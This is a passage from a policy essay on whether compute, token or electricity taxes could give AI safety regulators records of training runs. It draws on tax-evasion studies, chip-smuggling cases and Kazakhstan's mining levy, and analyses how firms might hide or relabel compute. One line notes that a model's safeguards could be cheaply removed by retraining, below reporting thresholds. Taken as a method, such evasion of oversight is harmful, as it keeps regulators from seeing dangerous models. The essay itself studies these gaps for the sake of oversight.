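An official with detailed invoices could estimate how much computing was bought, as well as how much was spent. If the chips cost $25,000 each, the provider bought 4,000 of them, which could supply at most 35 million chip-hours in a year. At $2 an hour, the lab bought 75 million chip-hours. If the provider supplied all those hours within a year, it must have used other chips too. On H100-type chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, 75 million chip-hours would amount to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough for a training run above the threshold in the 2023 executive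 order, but the lab might equally have used the time to answer customers' questions.

VAT does not ensure that the invoices are this detailed. The lab and the provider have opposite interests in the amount invoiced, but not in how the invoice describes the purchase. An invoice for "Cloud services, March" would support the lab's claim for credit as well as a list of jobs would, as long as both are taxed at the same rate. Even a detailed description may leave the tax base unclear. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a search engine's results counts as AI-related if those results later help to train a model, and the same question would apply to the search company's cloud bill.

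### What happens when someone else reports

In a Danish experiment, people evaded far less tax on income that a third party also reported. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes how tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 people who had filed income-tax returns. Taxpayers had evaded tax on between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of the income that a third party had also reported, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010). For income that only the taxpayer reported, the rate was about 37 per cent. This self-reported income was about 5 per cent of the total but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion the auditors found.

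The experiment randomized audits but not third-party reporting, so people with self-reported income may differ from other taxpayers in ways that make them more likely to cheat. Pomeranz dealt with part of this problem in Chile by comparing different kinds of sale within the same firm.

In December 2008, and again five months later, the Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms to say that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Pomeranz compared these firms with about 306,600 that received no letter. Over the next four months, the letters raised the VAT declared by the median firm by 7.6 per cent. Other firms received a letter about the authority's website or one praising Chile's honest taxpayers, and neither had much effect.

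The firms that responded did so mainly by declaring more sales to consumers, who have no use for an invoice. Among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and other businesses, the warning letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been declaring their business sales more honestly than their consumer sales, because a buyer's records could expose them. This assumes that the letter did not make firms think particularly about consumer sales.

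In a second experiment, Pomeranz tested whether threatening one firm with an audit also changes what its trading partners declare. The tax authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned half of them that an audit was coming. Because of delays and a large earthquake, it audited only about 27 per cent of the firms, but the audits identified 2,829 trading partners. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while their customers showed no clear change. This would fit with the warned firms starting to ask their suppliers for proper invoices. It also suggests that the paper trail had deterred little evasion among these firms until an audit seemed likely.

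Most Chilean firms kept records of their sales and purchases, often in handwritten books, instead of sending their invoices to the tax authority. Officials saw the records only in an audit, but the records still deterred evasion. A VAT on computing time could work the same way, with accurate invoices kept in company files. The tax office would collect the right amount, but a safety regulator would have no database to search.

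The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to create the missing record of shops' sales to consumers. From October 2007, shoppers could give their taxpayer number at the till and receive a share of the shop's VAT, worth about 1 per cent of what they had spent. The state later added a lottery, with one ticket for every $50 of purchases. Shoppers could also go online to check whether a shop had reported their receipts, and complain if it had not. By the end of 2011, 13 million people had opened an online account.

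*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, whose customers are mostly businesses. The two groups' reported revenue had moved closely together before the scheme. Over the following four years, retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21 per cent more than wholesalers'. Shops also reported 3 per cent more revenue after a customer first complained about them. After subtracting the cost of the rewards, the state's tax revenue rose by 9.3 per cent.

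### When firms change another line

A tax office can also catch a firm under-reporting one figure and still collect very little. Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' past income-tax returns with purchases reported by their customers, credit-card sales, customs data and bank records. In 2011 and 2012, it sent nearly 8,000 notices to firms that appeared to have under-reported their revenue. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 per cent of the notified firms filed an amended return.

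The firms that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. They were amending returns for past years, so the added costs were not new spending in response to the notice. They most often put these costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials would have found hard to check.

One version of the notice gives the example of a firm that declared revenue of $190,500, which was $64,800 less than the authority's own figure of $255,300. If the firm corrected its revenue but also raised its costs by the average amount, its costs would rise by about $62,200 and its profit by only $2,600. Ecuadorian firms had to distribute 15 per cent of their profits to employees and pay 25 per cent tax on the rest, so the extra tax would be about $550. Without the added costs, it would be nearly $13,800.

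Some notices left out the amount the authority had found. Firms that amended their returns after receiving one of these reported only 36 cents of each missing dollar, compared with 93 cents when the notice included the amount. Many firms apparently admitted only what they thought officials could prove.

VAT makes it harder for a firm to overstate its purchases, because the credit it claims should match the tax its supplier reports on the sale. Naritomi found that when firms in São Paulo had to report more revenue, they reported higher expenses, but the added expenses offset only part of the added revenue.

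A compute tax with a lower rate for inference would have the same weakness as Ecuador's income tax. The compute provider might report that a lab used 75 million chip-hours, while only the lab reported how many were for training. If 50 million were for training, the lab could declare 30 million and report the other 20 million as inference. The total would still match the provider's report, but the tax return would understate training by 40 per cent. To prevent this, the provider would also have to report the split, using the kind of workload classification that Heim and colleagues describe.

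### Where the chain breaks

VAT produces no buyer's record when an AI lab sells a subscription to a consumer. Card payments leave other evidence, of the kind Ecuador's tax authority used for its notices. The lab could still hide some revenue, but the missing records matter less to a safety regulator, because a list of chatbot subscriptions would not reveal a training run.

Carousel fraud exploits the way the EU taxes trade between its members. A business that buys goods from another EU country does not pay VAT to the seller and is supposed to declare the VAT at home. A fraudster could buy $100 million of chips this way, resell them to a domestic firm for $120 million, including $20 million of VAT, and disappear with the VAT. The domestic firm would still claim a $20 million credit for the VAT it paid. It might then sell the chips back across the border, free of VAT, and the fraud could start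 again. Small, valuable goods such as computer chips suit this fraud because they are cheap to move.

The invoices in a carousel fraud can all match, because the fraudster issues a proper invoice but doesn't pay the tax. A tax office therefore has to check payments as well as invoices. A regulator who used the same invoices to estimate how many chips were in the country would count the same chips again each time they passed through the chain.

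Services bought from abroad create another gap. Suppose a European lab rents $150 million of computing time from an American provider that has no base in Europe. Under the reverse charge rule, the lab declares the $30 million of VAT itself and normally claims it back as a credit on the same return. It then pays no VAT on the purchase, and no European seller files a return to compare with the lab's. If the lab left out both entries, the government would lose no money, so a tax office would have little financial reason to look for them. The European Commission (2026) has scheduled a mandatory reverse charge for suppliers without a local establishment, starting in July 2028. If such rules also cover cloud computing, officials will depend even more on the buyer's own declaration.

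### The company that sends itself no invoice

VAT records leave the largest gap for a safety regulator when one company makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models. If the three companies in the worked example merged, the new company would still sell $220 million of model access and charge $44 million in VAT. It would have no credits to subtract, so the government would collect $44 million as before. But there would no longer be invoices for chips and computing time, the only ones that could have shown how many chips the company had and how many hours they ran.

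Economists generally regard this as a strength of VAT, because the tax does not encourage firms to merge or split up. It also means the tax office loses no revenue when the invoices disappear, so it has no financial reason to demand a replacement.

No AI company makes everything itself. Google designs AI chips, installs them in its own data centres and uses them to train its Gemini models, but other companies manufacture the chips. Those manufacturers' invoices could help officials estimate how many chips Google received, but not how it used them.

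The largest developers often own their hardware because renting at that scale is expensive. A company that can keep tens of thousands of chips busy for years avoids paying the cloud provider's profit margin by buying them, and it can avoid part of the chip designer's margin by designing its own. Google and some other big technology companies also had data centres long before they had large language models. Owning the whole system lets a developer design the chips and the network to suit its models, and avoid revealing its plans to a cloud provider that may be a competitor.

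Labs that started without data centres, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have rented much of their computing from large cloud companies, so their training generates invoices. Some of those cloud companies have also invested in the labs, which may affect the price they charge. If the price per chip-hour were low, officials would underestimate a lab's computing from the invoice total alone, so they would still need the number of hours.

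A tax law could require an integrated company to bill itself for computing time at a market price. The resulting record would not be independent, because the same company would be both buyer and seller. The closest equivalent in the Danish study is income that only the taxpayer reported. Splitting the company into subsidiaries might not help, since many countries let closely related companies register for VAT as a single taxpayer and ignore sales between them.

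### Electronic invoices and a compute feed

Chilean officials had to visit a firm or call it in to compare its books with a supplier's. Governments increasingly require electronic invoices in a standard format, which software can compare automatically. In March 2025, the EU agreed a package of rules called VAT in the Digital Age (European Commission, 2025). Since 14 April 2025, EU countries have been free to require electronic invoices for domestic sales, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA) package finally adopted*.

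The EU-wide reporting system will not start until 1 July 2030, when businesses that sell to businesses in other EU countries will have to issue electronic invoices and report the transactions digitally. Countries with their own real-time systems have until 2035 to align them with the EU system. VATCalc's *July 2030* describes a reporting deadline of ten days. In June 2026, officials were working on the third draft of the guidance, and governments and businesses still disagreed about many of the definitions.

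The plans include a central EU database linked to customs records and a system that tracks payments, according to VATupdate's *EU ViDA Digital Reporting and E-Invoicing Requirements Set for July 2030 Implementation* (2025). These links could help officials spot invoices for goods that never moved or that nobody paid for. Buyers will also need an electronic invoice to claim their VAT credit, which gives them a strong reason to insist on one. Accountancy Europe's *VAT in the Digital Age* (2025) warns that many tax authorities and businesses, especially smaller firms, will find the rules hard to put into practice.

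Compute providers could send a similar feed to a government. A standard electronic invoice would identify the buyer and seller and give a date, description, quantity and price. For the 69-day training run on 20,000 rented chips described earlier, the provider might issue three monthly invoices totaling 33 million chip-hours, or $66 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the lab also rented chips for inference, the provider might combine the training and inference hours on one line.

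A safety regulator would need a separate entry for each job, listing the type and number of chips, the data centre, the start and end times, and whether the customer declared it as training or inference. The provider could attach its power and chip-activity logs. Collecting these records would be much less work than asking every small business to change its invoices, because a few large providers already hold most of the information.

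The feed would also have to be faster than a monthly invoice. If training began on 1 March and the provider billed at the end of the month and reported ten days later, the regulator would first hear of it around 10 April, 40 days into the 69-day run. A provider that sent a daily list of large jobs could alert the regulator by 2 March.

Lawmakers could copy the VAT rule that a business needs a proper invoice to claim a credit. The compute provider might pay the full tax on every chip-hour, and the lab could claim a partial refund for inference, but only if the provider had reported the job in detail. Labs would therefore press their providers to send complete records, but they would still have a reason to label training as inference. A provider that wanted to keep a customer might not object, so the tax office would have to audit the labels.

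The rule would also need to cover jobs that a provider runs for its own AI teams. Otherwise, Google's feed could list a small customer's experiment but leave out the training of Gemini. No outside customer would have a matching record of these internal jobs, so officials would have to check them against chip deliveries and electricity bills instead.

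## How firms would escape the tax, and what that does to the records

Officials can check a company's internal computing against chip deliveries and electricity bills only while the chips and the power stay within their reach. A tax gives the company a reason to move them or describe them differently. Avoidance means lawfully arranging business to owe less tax, while evasion means hiding or misstating what is owed. Both reduce tax revenue, but they weaken safety oversight only if computing drops out of the records, so some lawful avoidance does more damage to oversight than some evasion. For example, a lab that trains its next model abroad may leave no domestic record of the run. If the lab instead trained at home and illegally reported half its true token count, its power supplier would still have a record of the electricity it used.

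### Moving abroad, self-hosting and integrating

Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water may lead AI companies to "shop" for the places with the lowest taxes and move computation offshore. Training is easier to move than inference, because no customer is waiting for an answer. If the Virginia lab rented 20,000 chips in another country for its training run, no American utility or data centre would have a record of the work. The lab would still want to deduct the foreign provider's bill from its taxable profit, so the tax office would learn roughly how much the lab had spent, but not how many chip-hours it had used unless the law required an itemised invoice.

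Firms already rent computing abroad for reasons other than tax. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it generally lets Chinese customers rent the same chips in other countries, subject to sanctions checks and limits on their use, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Customers can move inference abroad even if the labs stay where they are. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises the economist David Friedman's objection that a tax on American providers works as a subsidy for foreign ones, because American businesses would send their requests abroad. An American overseer would then see less inference at home and could not tell where it had gone.

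Self-hosting is a central weakness of the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. They describe a company that stops buying access to a model and runs an open-weight one on its own machines, where regulators can't see it. This is legal if the tax covers only tokens that a provider sells, but if the tax also covers internal use, it is evasion when the company doesn't declare that use.

The AI Daily Brief expects large firms to self-host, negotiate discounts and reserve capacity, which smaller firms would find harder. Token tax returns would then cover a shrinking and unrepresentative share of AI use. They would miss a law firm's private chatbot, which an overseer can probably manage without knowing about, but they would also miss a company retraining an open model on its own machines, for instance to remove its safeguards. A tax on chips or electricity would still reach that company,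 because it has to buy and power the machines.

A lab can also avoid a tax on cloud sales by building its own data centre, which means there is no provider's invoice. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on a company that is both developer and compute provider, so the company would remain liable, but it would be auditing itself.

### Staying below a threshold

Most proposals exempt small operators. Virginia's electricity tax starts at one megawatt of capacity, and Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies with revenue below a set threshold. These exemptions reduce paperwork, but they give firms a reason to look smaller than they are.

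Spain offers good evidence on how firms respond to closer tax monitoring. Its tax authority has a Large Taxpayers Unit, which monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that companies bunch just below that threshold to avoid the scrutiny. *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, an earlier version of the study, uses the accounts of almost every Spanish firm from 1999 to 2007 and estimates that the firms that bunched cut their reported revenue by an average of €101,000, or 1.7 per cent. In another early version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez put the largest reduction at 7.5 per cent and found suggestive evidence that firms below the threshold misreported their spending on materials and labour.

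Bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. A paper trail makes cheating harder mainly when somebody has time to read it, so a firm with many invoices has more to fear from the unit. The same would probably hold for compute providers, which keep unusually detailed records.

Firms could avoid a training-compute threshold more easily than Spain's revenue threshold. Under the European Commission's 30 per cent tolerance, a developer whose run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.5 × 10²⁴. If the tax began at 10²⁵, the developer would owe nothing, and an overseer who relied on tax returns might never learn that the model exists.

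Physical thresholds are harder to avoid for frontier training. One megawatt powers about 800 H100s, before cooling and networking. An inference company could spread its chips over many small sites and serve customers just as well. A lab training on 20,000 chips would need at least 25 one-megawatt sites, with much slower connections between them. A low threshold on power capacity would therefore leave many small operators out of the records, but few frontier training runs.

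### Doing more with less computing

A lab can also reduce its tax by using its chips more efficiently. The training run in the earlier example, of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used 33 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the lab raised utilisation to 50 per cent, the same run would take about 27 million chip-hours, and at $0.20 per chip-hour the tax would fall from $6.7 million to $5.3 million. The lab's tax return would be accurate, but an official who still assumed 40 per cent utilisation would underestimate the run's compute by a fifth.

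Better algorithms would make the records a worse guide to what models can do, even when firms report accurately. If a new training method needed half the operations, the tax return would correctly show a smaller run, even though the model was just as capable. Tighter audits wouldn't help. The remedy is to lower the training-compute threshold over time.

Under a token tax, firms would save some tax by changing how they split text into tokens. Irwin and colleagues expect providers to redesign their tokenisers so that the same text takes fewer tokens, and they welcome this as a way to save energy. Friedman objects that a flat charge per token would favour some providers over others because of how they split text, which is unrelated to any harm the tax is meant to address. A 20 per cent fall in reported tokens might mean less use or just a new tokeniser. Officials could tell which if tax returns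 named the tokeniser and its version.

### When hiding pays

Economists usually model evasion as a gamble. A firm that reports a chip-hour pays the tax, *t*. A firm that hides it pays nothing if officials never find out. If they do, with probability *p*, it pays the tax plus a fine of *f* times the tax. The expected payment on a hidden chip-hour is therefore *p* × *t* × (1 + *f*), and a firm that cares only about money hides the chip-hour when

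*t* × [1 − *p*(1 + *f*)] > the cost of hiding it.

The cost of hiding compute might include a shell company, a second set of books or software that fakes the logs. Suppose hiding costs $0.05 per chip-hour, the chance of detection is 30 per cent, and a firm that is caught pays the tax plus a fine of 75 per cent of the tax. The expected saving from hiding is then 1 − 0.3 × 1.75, or 0.475, times the tax. At a tax of $0.20 per chip-hour, the firm expects to save $0.095, which is more than the cost of hiding, so it hides. At a tax of $0.05, it expects to save about $0.024, which is less than the cost of hiding, so it reports.

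A higher rate can therefore worsen the records. With these numbers, hiding compute becomes more profitable than reporting it once the tax passes about $0.105 per chip-hour, or roughly 5 per cent if a chip rents for $2 an hour. That is half the rate Weinberg offered to pay on tokens. Hiding the whole 33-million-chip-hour run would gain the lab about $1.5 million at the higher rate and cost it about $0.9 million at the lower one.

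Detection changes the picture more than the rate does:

| Chance of detection | Expected saving per hidden chip-hour, tax of $0.05 | Expected saving per hidden chip-hour, tax of $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.041 | $0.165 |
| 30% | $0.024 | $0.095 |
| 45% | $0.011 | $0.043 |
| 60% | −$0.003 | −$0.010 |

At the $0.20 rate, the firm starts reporting once the chance of detection reaches 43 per cent. It would also report at the original 30 per cent if the fine were twice as large. Above 57 per cent, hiding loses money at any tax rate, even if hiding costs nothing. A high tax rate threatens the records mainly where nobody else reports the same computing, as the Danish audits suggest. Better technical audits of token counts would help by raising the chance of detection.

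The model doesn't apply to lawful avoidance, which carries no risk of a fine. A firm moves its computing abroad as soon as the tax exceeds the extra cost of working there. If that cost were also $0.05 per chip-hour, the firm would leave at any tax above $0.05, well before it would start to cheat. Existing rates are far lower. Virginia's electricity tax comes to about $0.014 an hour for an H100 that draws 1.25 kilowatts, so a firm with these costs would neither move its computing abroad nor hide it.

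I would treat the exact figures with caution because the model leaves out prison, lost customers and the suspicion that a fraud conviction would cast on a lab's other reports. It also sets the chance of detection in advance, although a hidden site with 20,000 chips is much easier to find than one with 200.

### Smuggled chips

A chip tax or a national inventory would require governments to keep track of AI chips. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the smuggling of accelerators into China, although this breaks export controls rather than tax law.

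Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

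The biggest unknown is how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because research on tax evasion gives a similar figure. This is close to the 30 per cent in the worked example but can't confirm it, because the assumption is partly based on tax research.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people who worked at Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that they charged a third man in December 2026. He allegedly used his own companies to conceal that the orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that the smugglers set up dummy servers to show US inspectors after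 the real ones had left for China. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are at large.

An inspector who only counts servers can be fooled by empty cases. Requiring each server to perform a known calculation would make this harder, although a smuggler might borrow working servers for the day of the inspection.

The Megaspeed case shows what a stock account for chips would look like. Epoch AI cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed servers equivalent to about 86,000. A distillery officer who found a gap that size would have charged tax on the missing stock, which here is about 50,000 GPUs. Nobody has publicly established where those chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled. Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate. If they are connected, as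 the new indictment alleges, some chips may be counted twice in the total of nearly 300,000.

Trade records provide a check that doesn't require an inspection. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Comparing two customs offices' records works like matching a buyer's and a seller's invoices for VAT. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with South-East Asian trade data and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

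These methods find chips late. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. A tax office can still demand back taxes and fines after a late discovery, but a safety overseer who learns in 2026 about chips that disappeared in 2024 may have missed every model trained on them.

A compute tax would also give smugglers a weaker motive than export controls do. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, or $12,500 to $25,000 extra on a $25,000 chip. The tax on a chip that ran continuously for five years would be about $8,800 at $0.20 per chip-hour, and $2,200 at $0.05. Few people would set up a smuggling network to save so little on each chip. A lab might still buy chips smuggled for other reasons, and those would be missing from the tax office's inventory.

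### Kazakhstan's levy on cryptocurrency mining

Kazakhstan has the closest thing to a working compute tax, a charge on the electricity that cryptocurrency miners use. Miners run machines that repeatedly guess the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. Most of these machines are useless for AI, but mining, like AI, uses a lot of electricity for computing, and a miner can work in almost any building with enough power.

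Many Bitcoin miners moved to Kazakhstan after China began cracking down on mining in May 2021. CoinDesk (2022) reported that by August the country had 18 per cent of the Bitcoin network's computing power, second only to the United States. Its grid began to run short of electricity that autumn.

Officials had little idea how much mining took place outside the register. Cyprus Mail's *Crypto boom strains Kazakhstan's coal-powered energy grid* (2021) reported that, in November 2021, the energy ministry said unregistered miners might be using up to 1.2 gigawatts, against 600 megawatts for registered ones. CoinDesk reported that the energy minister put the unregistered figure at 340 megawatts in the same month. By these estimates, unregistered miners used between a third and two-thirds of the electricity that went to mining. Some of them told reporters they were considering registering but did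 not know how heavily the government would tax them.

Kazakhstan's levy on digital mining began on 1 January 2022 at 1 tenge, less than a quarter of a US cent, per kilowatt-hour. The levy did not apply to firms that only hosted other people's machines, although this was one of the most common businesses in the industry, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*. The tax office also depended on the government department for information security to identify the miners. Every quarter, the department had to send it data on those who owed the levy, according to Mondaq's *Legal alert on digital mining*. A regulator's records therefore supported the tax, which is the reverse of the side-route argument.

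The levy alone did not make hidden miners come forward. In three days in February 2022, energy officials and police stopped 34 illegal sites with a combined load of 202 megawatts (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*). By mid-March the financial monitoring agency had seized 67,000 machines and opened 25 criminal cases. CoinDesk (2022) reported that inspectors also found that the chairman of a power company that supplied more than two million people was involved in mining.

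President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had called the 1 tenge rate "negligible". In July he signed a law that raised it, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022). From 2023 the rate depended on what a miner paid for power. The Astana Times reported that it ranged from 1 tenge, for miners who paid at least 24 tenge per kilowatt-hour, to 25 tenge, for those with the cheapest electricity.

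In early 2023, more than a year after the levy began, Kazakhstan introduced reliable metering through a separate law on digital assets. The law required miners to install automatic electricity meters and buy power within a quota. Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan introduces new regulation of digital assets* (2023) also describes rules for mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the coins. A pool must have a physical location in the country and official accreditation.

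Kazakhstan's records on crypto mining are now far better than anything a government holds on AI computing. The country has registered 415,000 mining machines since 2023, according to a vice minister's figures in Digital Money Box's *Kazakhstan Crypto Skyrockets to $1.4B as Nation Targets Central Asia Crypto Dominance*. Mining pools must tell the tax office by the 25th of each month how they divided the previous month's coins, according to Unicase's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency* (2026). An auditor can compare a miner's machines, electricity use and coins, and the coin figures come from a third party, the pool. The number of coins is on average proportional to the number of guesses the machines make, so it roughly measures the computing, whereas an AI lab's computing produces no such measure.

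Since 2026, the levy has also helped enforce the metering rule. The usual rate is 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour, but a miner with no meter, or a broken one, owes 25. A one-megawatt site that ran for 30 days would owe 1.4 million tenge with a working meter and 18 million without one. A compute tax could similarly charge the full rate on all of a data centre's capacity unless the operator kept approved logs.

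Miners that generate their own electricity pay half the usual rate, which would be a poor model for AI because their power use is harder for an outsider to check. Virginia instead makes data centres that generate their own electricity report to a second agency.

Kazakhstan has fewer registered crypto miners than it did in 2022. Daniyar Mubarakov, the head of the industry's trade association, said in an interview in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing* (2025) that 195 miners had registered in 2022 but only 55 remained in 2024. Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* reports that the number had risen to 78 by August 2026, and that 35 of those miners had their own data centres.

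Mubarakov put the country's official output for 2024 at 3,290 bitcoins, about 1.5 per cent of those created that year. The 18 per cent share of 2021 included unregistered miners, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but legal mining is clearly a small remnant of the boom. The levy's rate alone can't explain the fall, because Kazakhstan also introduced licences and power quotas and made miners sell most of their coins through approved exchanges. Mubarakov says some companies moved to Finland.

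Nobody seems to know how many miners are still outside the system. Cryptopolitan's *Kazakhstan counts $2.3M in losses to unlicensed mining activities since 2024* (2025) reports official figures of 17 criminal cases and 1.3 billion tenge in lost state revenue, but these cover only what investigators found. The cases also show how miners hid. Tengrinews' *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana* describes a farm of nearly 1,300 machines that ran in the capital from 2022 to 2024, disguised as an engine-processing centre.

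In East Kazakhstan, investigators say that power companies spent two years secretly supplying cryptocurrency mining farms with electricity meant for homes and public buildings. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports illegal profits of 9 billion tenge. An electricity tax relies on suppliers for independent records of how much power firms use, but here the suppliers were allegedly part of the fraud.

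The levy has not raised much money either. Legal miners paid about 35 billion tenge in taxes between 2023 and May 2026, Valiyeva reports, but most of it was VAT on imported machines. Kazakhstan got its machine counts and meters because it was short of electricity and passed a licensing law, not because of the tax, though the tax now helps to keep the meters running.

### How governments could answer

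Supporters of a compute tax can reply that AI has very few chip suppliers, which makes the first delivery of a chip easy to record. Even outsiders can estimate shipments. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch also uses customs records to estimate how AI chips are spread among countries. But smuggling begins after the first delivery, and Nvidia's dominance did not prevent the diversions that prosecutors allege. A supplier's list would have to be updated whenever chips were resold. One way to do this might be to hold the registered owner liable for the tax until the next owner registered.

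Another reply is that large data centres are hard to hide. Kazakhstan's experience is only partly a guide here, because mining machines barely need to communicate and can be scattered among basements and abandoned factories, where some of the country's unregistered farms were. A frontier training run is much harder to hide because it needs fast links and usually a single large site, but inference on a few hundred chips is about as easy to hide as mining. Even when a data centre is visible, nobody can tell from the outside what the machines are doing or, if the allegation about dummy servers is true, whether they are real.

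Irwin and colleagues would counter offshoring by taxing tokens where the customer is. If a customer in Greece used a model hosted in a low-tax country, Greece would collect the tax, so the company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers. This protects the revenue better than it protects the records, because Greece would learn how many tokens its residents bought but not where the chips were. A training run has no customers, so no country would tax it and it wouldn't appear in any tax return. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, which leaves out a chatbot that one business sells to another.

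In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, an article published three months before his bill, Casar (2026) wrote that the tax should measure both the number of tokens and the computing power "used to train and use AI models". He wanted to stop companies from gaming their token counts, but this approach would also have served an overseer better than the bill's formula, which relies on the value of the tokens and the company's receipts. Irwin and colleagues would also welcome a combined tax on tokens and FLOP.

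Token and chip-hour counts are harder to falsify when a firm has to report both. In the earlier example, the Virginia lab used 7.2 million chip-hours to serve 10 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 million tokens per chip-hour. If it reported only 5 trillion tokens, that ratio would fall by half. The lab could restore the ratio by also hiding half of its chip-hours, but its electricity bill and chip invoices would make that difficult. It could instead relabel those chip-hours as training, but Casar's original tax would have covered training too.

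A low ratio of tokens to chip-hours would not prove fraud, because a larger model or a lack of customers at night also lowers it. Officials would need to compare similar models on similar chips and ask for logs when a figure looked odd. The greater benefit for an overseer is that the return would also cover training. In the month when the Virginia lab moved all 30,000 chips to training, it would have reported 21.6 million chip-hours and no tokens, and an official could have asked what it was building.

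## What tax records would add for a safety regulator, and who could see them

The official who noticed the Virginia lab's 21.6 million chip-hours would work for a tax office, and tax secrecy would usually prevent them from telling a safety regulator about the lab's training.

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make AI developers report to them directly. A compute tax adds to oversight only if its records contain information that those reports don't and the safety regulator can see the tax records.

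### What the return would contain

A detailed return for a federal tax on computing time could require each compute provider to list, every quarter, its data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and the chip-hours that each large customer used. It could also list jobs above a certain size separately and mark each as training or inference. None of the federal proposals would require that much detail. With such a return, a regulator could work out who held the compute, where it was, and roughly how much of it went into a training run, though converting chip-hours into FLOP would introduce errors.

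A compute-tax return would leave out most of the information that a 2026 bill would require about AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced in March, would have the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, require eight kinds of information about very large, risky or widely used models. The tax return would supply only one of these, the computing power that the developer used to train and operate the model. The other seven include the sources of the training data, the model's intended purposes and known risks, and its test results on questions about biological weapons and cybersecurity.

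A firm could also change a model's safeguards without the change showing on its tax return. If it retrained an open-weight model on eight chips for a day so that the model no longer refused dangerous requests, the job would take 192 chip-hours and add about $38 to the tax bill at $0.20 per chip-hour. A job that small would fall below any sensible reporting threshold.

### When it would arrive

Companies generally file US federal excise returns every quarter, a month after the quarter ends. If the 69-day training run on 20,000 chips from the earlier examples started on 10 January, it would end on 20 March. The return would be due on 30 April, 41 days after the run ended, and by then the lab might already have released the model.

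A run of that length that starts in the first 52 days of a 91-day quarter finishes before its first return is due. If it starts later, the return is due during the run but covers only the days before the quarter ended. For a run that began on 15 March, the April return would show 17 days of training, or about 8 million chip-hours, but not how much longer the lab planned to continue.

Records that arrive late are still useful. Heim and colleagues list attribution and forensics after an incident among the reasons to keep records of compute use. If a model of unknown origin attacked hospital networks in June, investigators could search the previous year's returns for companies that had used enough compute to train it. But a regulator that wanted to test a model before its release, or stop a training run, would need the information much sooner.

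### What regulators already receive

The EU's AI Act comes closest to collecting what a compute tax would measure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The run that began on 10 January would reach that figure on its fifteenth day, so the Commission should hear of it by 7 February. That is 82 days before the tax return and about six weeks before training ends.

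Developers must also keep documents that include training compute, training time and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Those with models above the threshold must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

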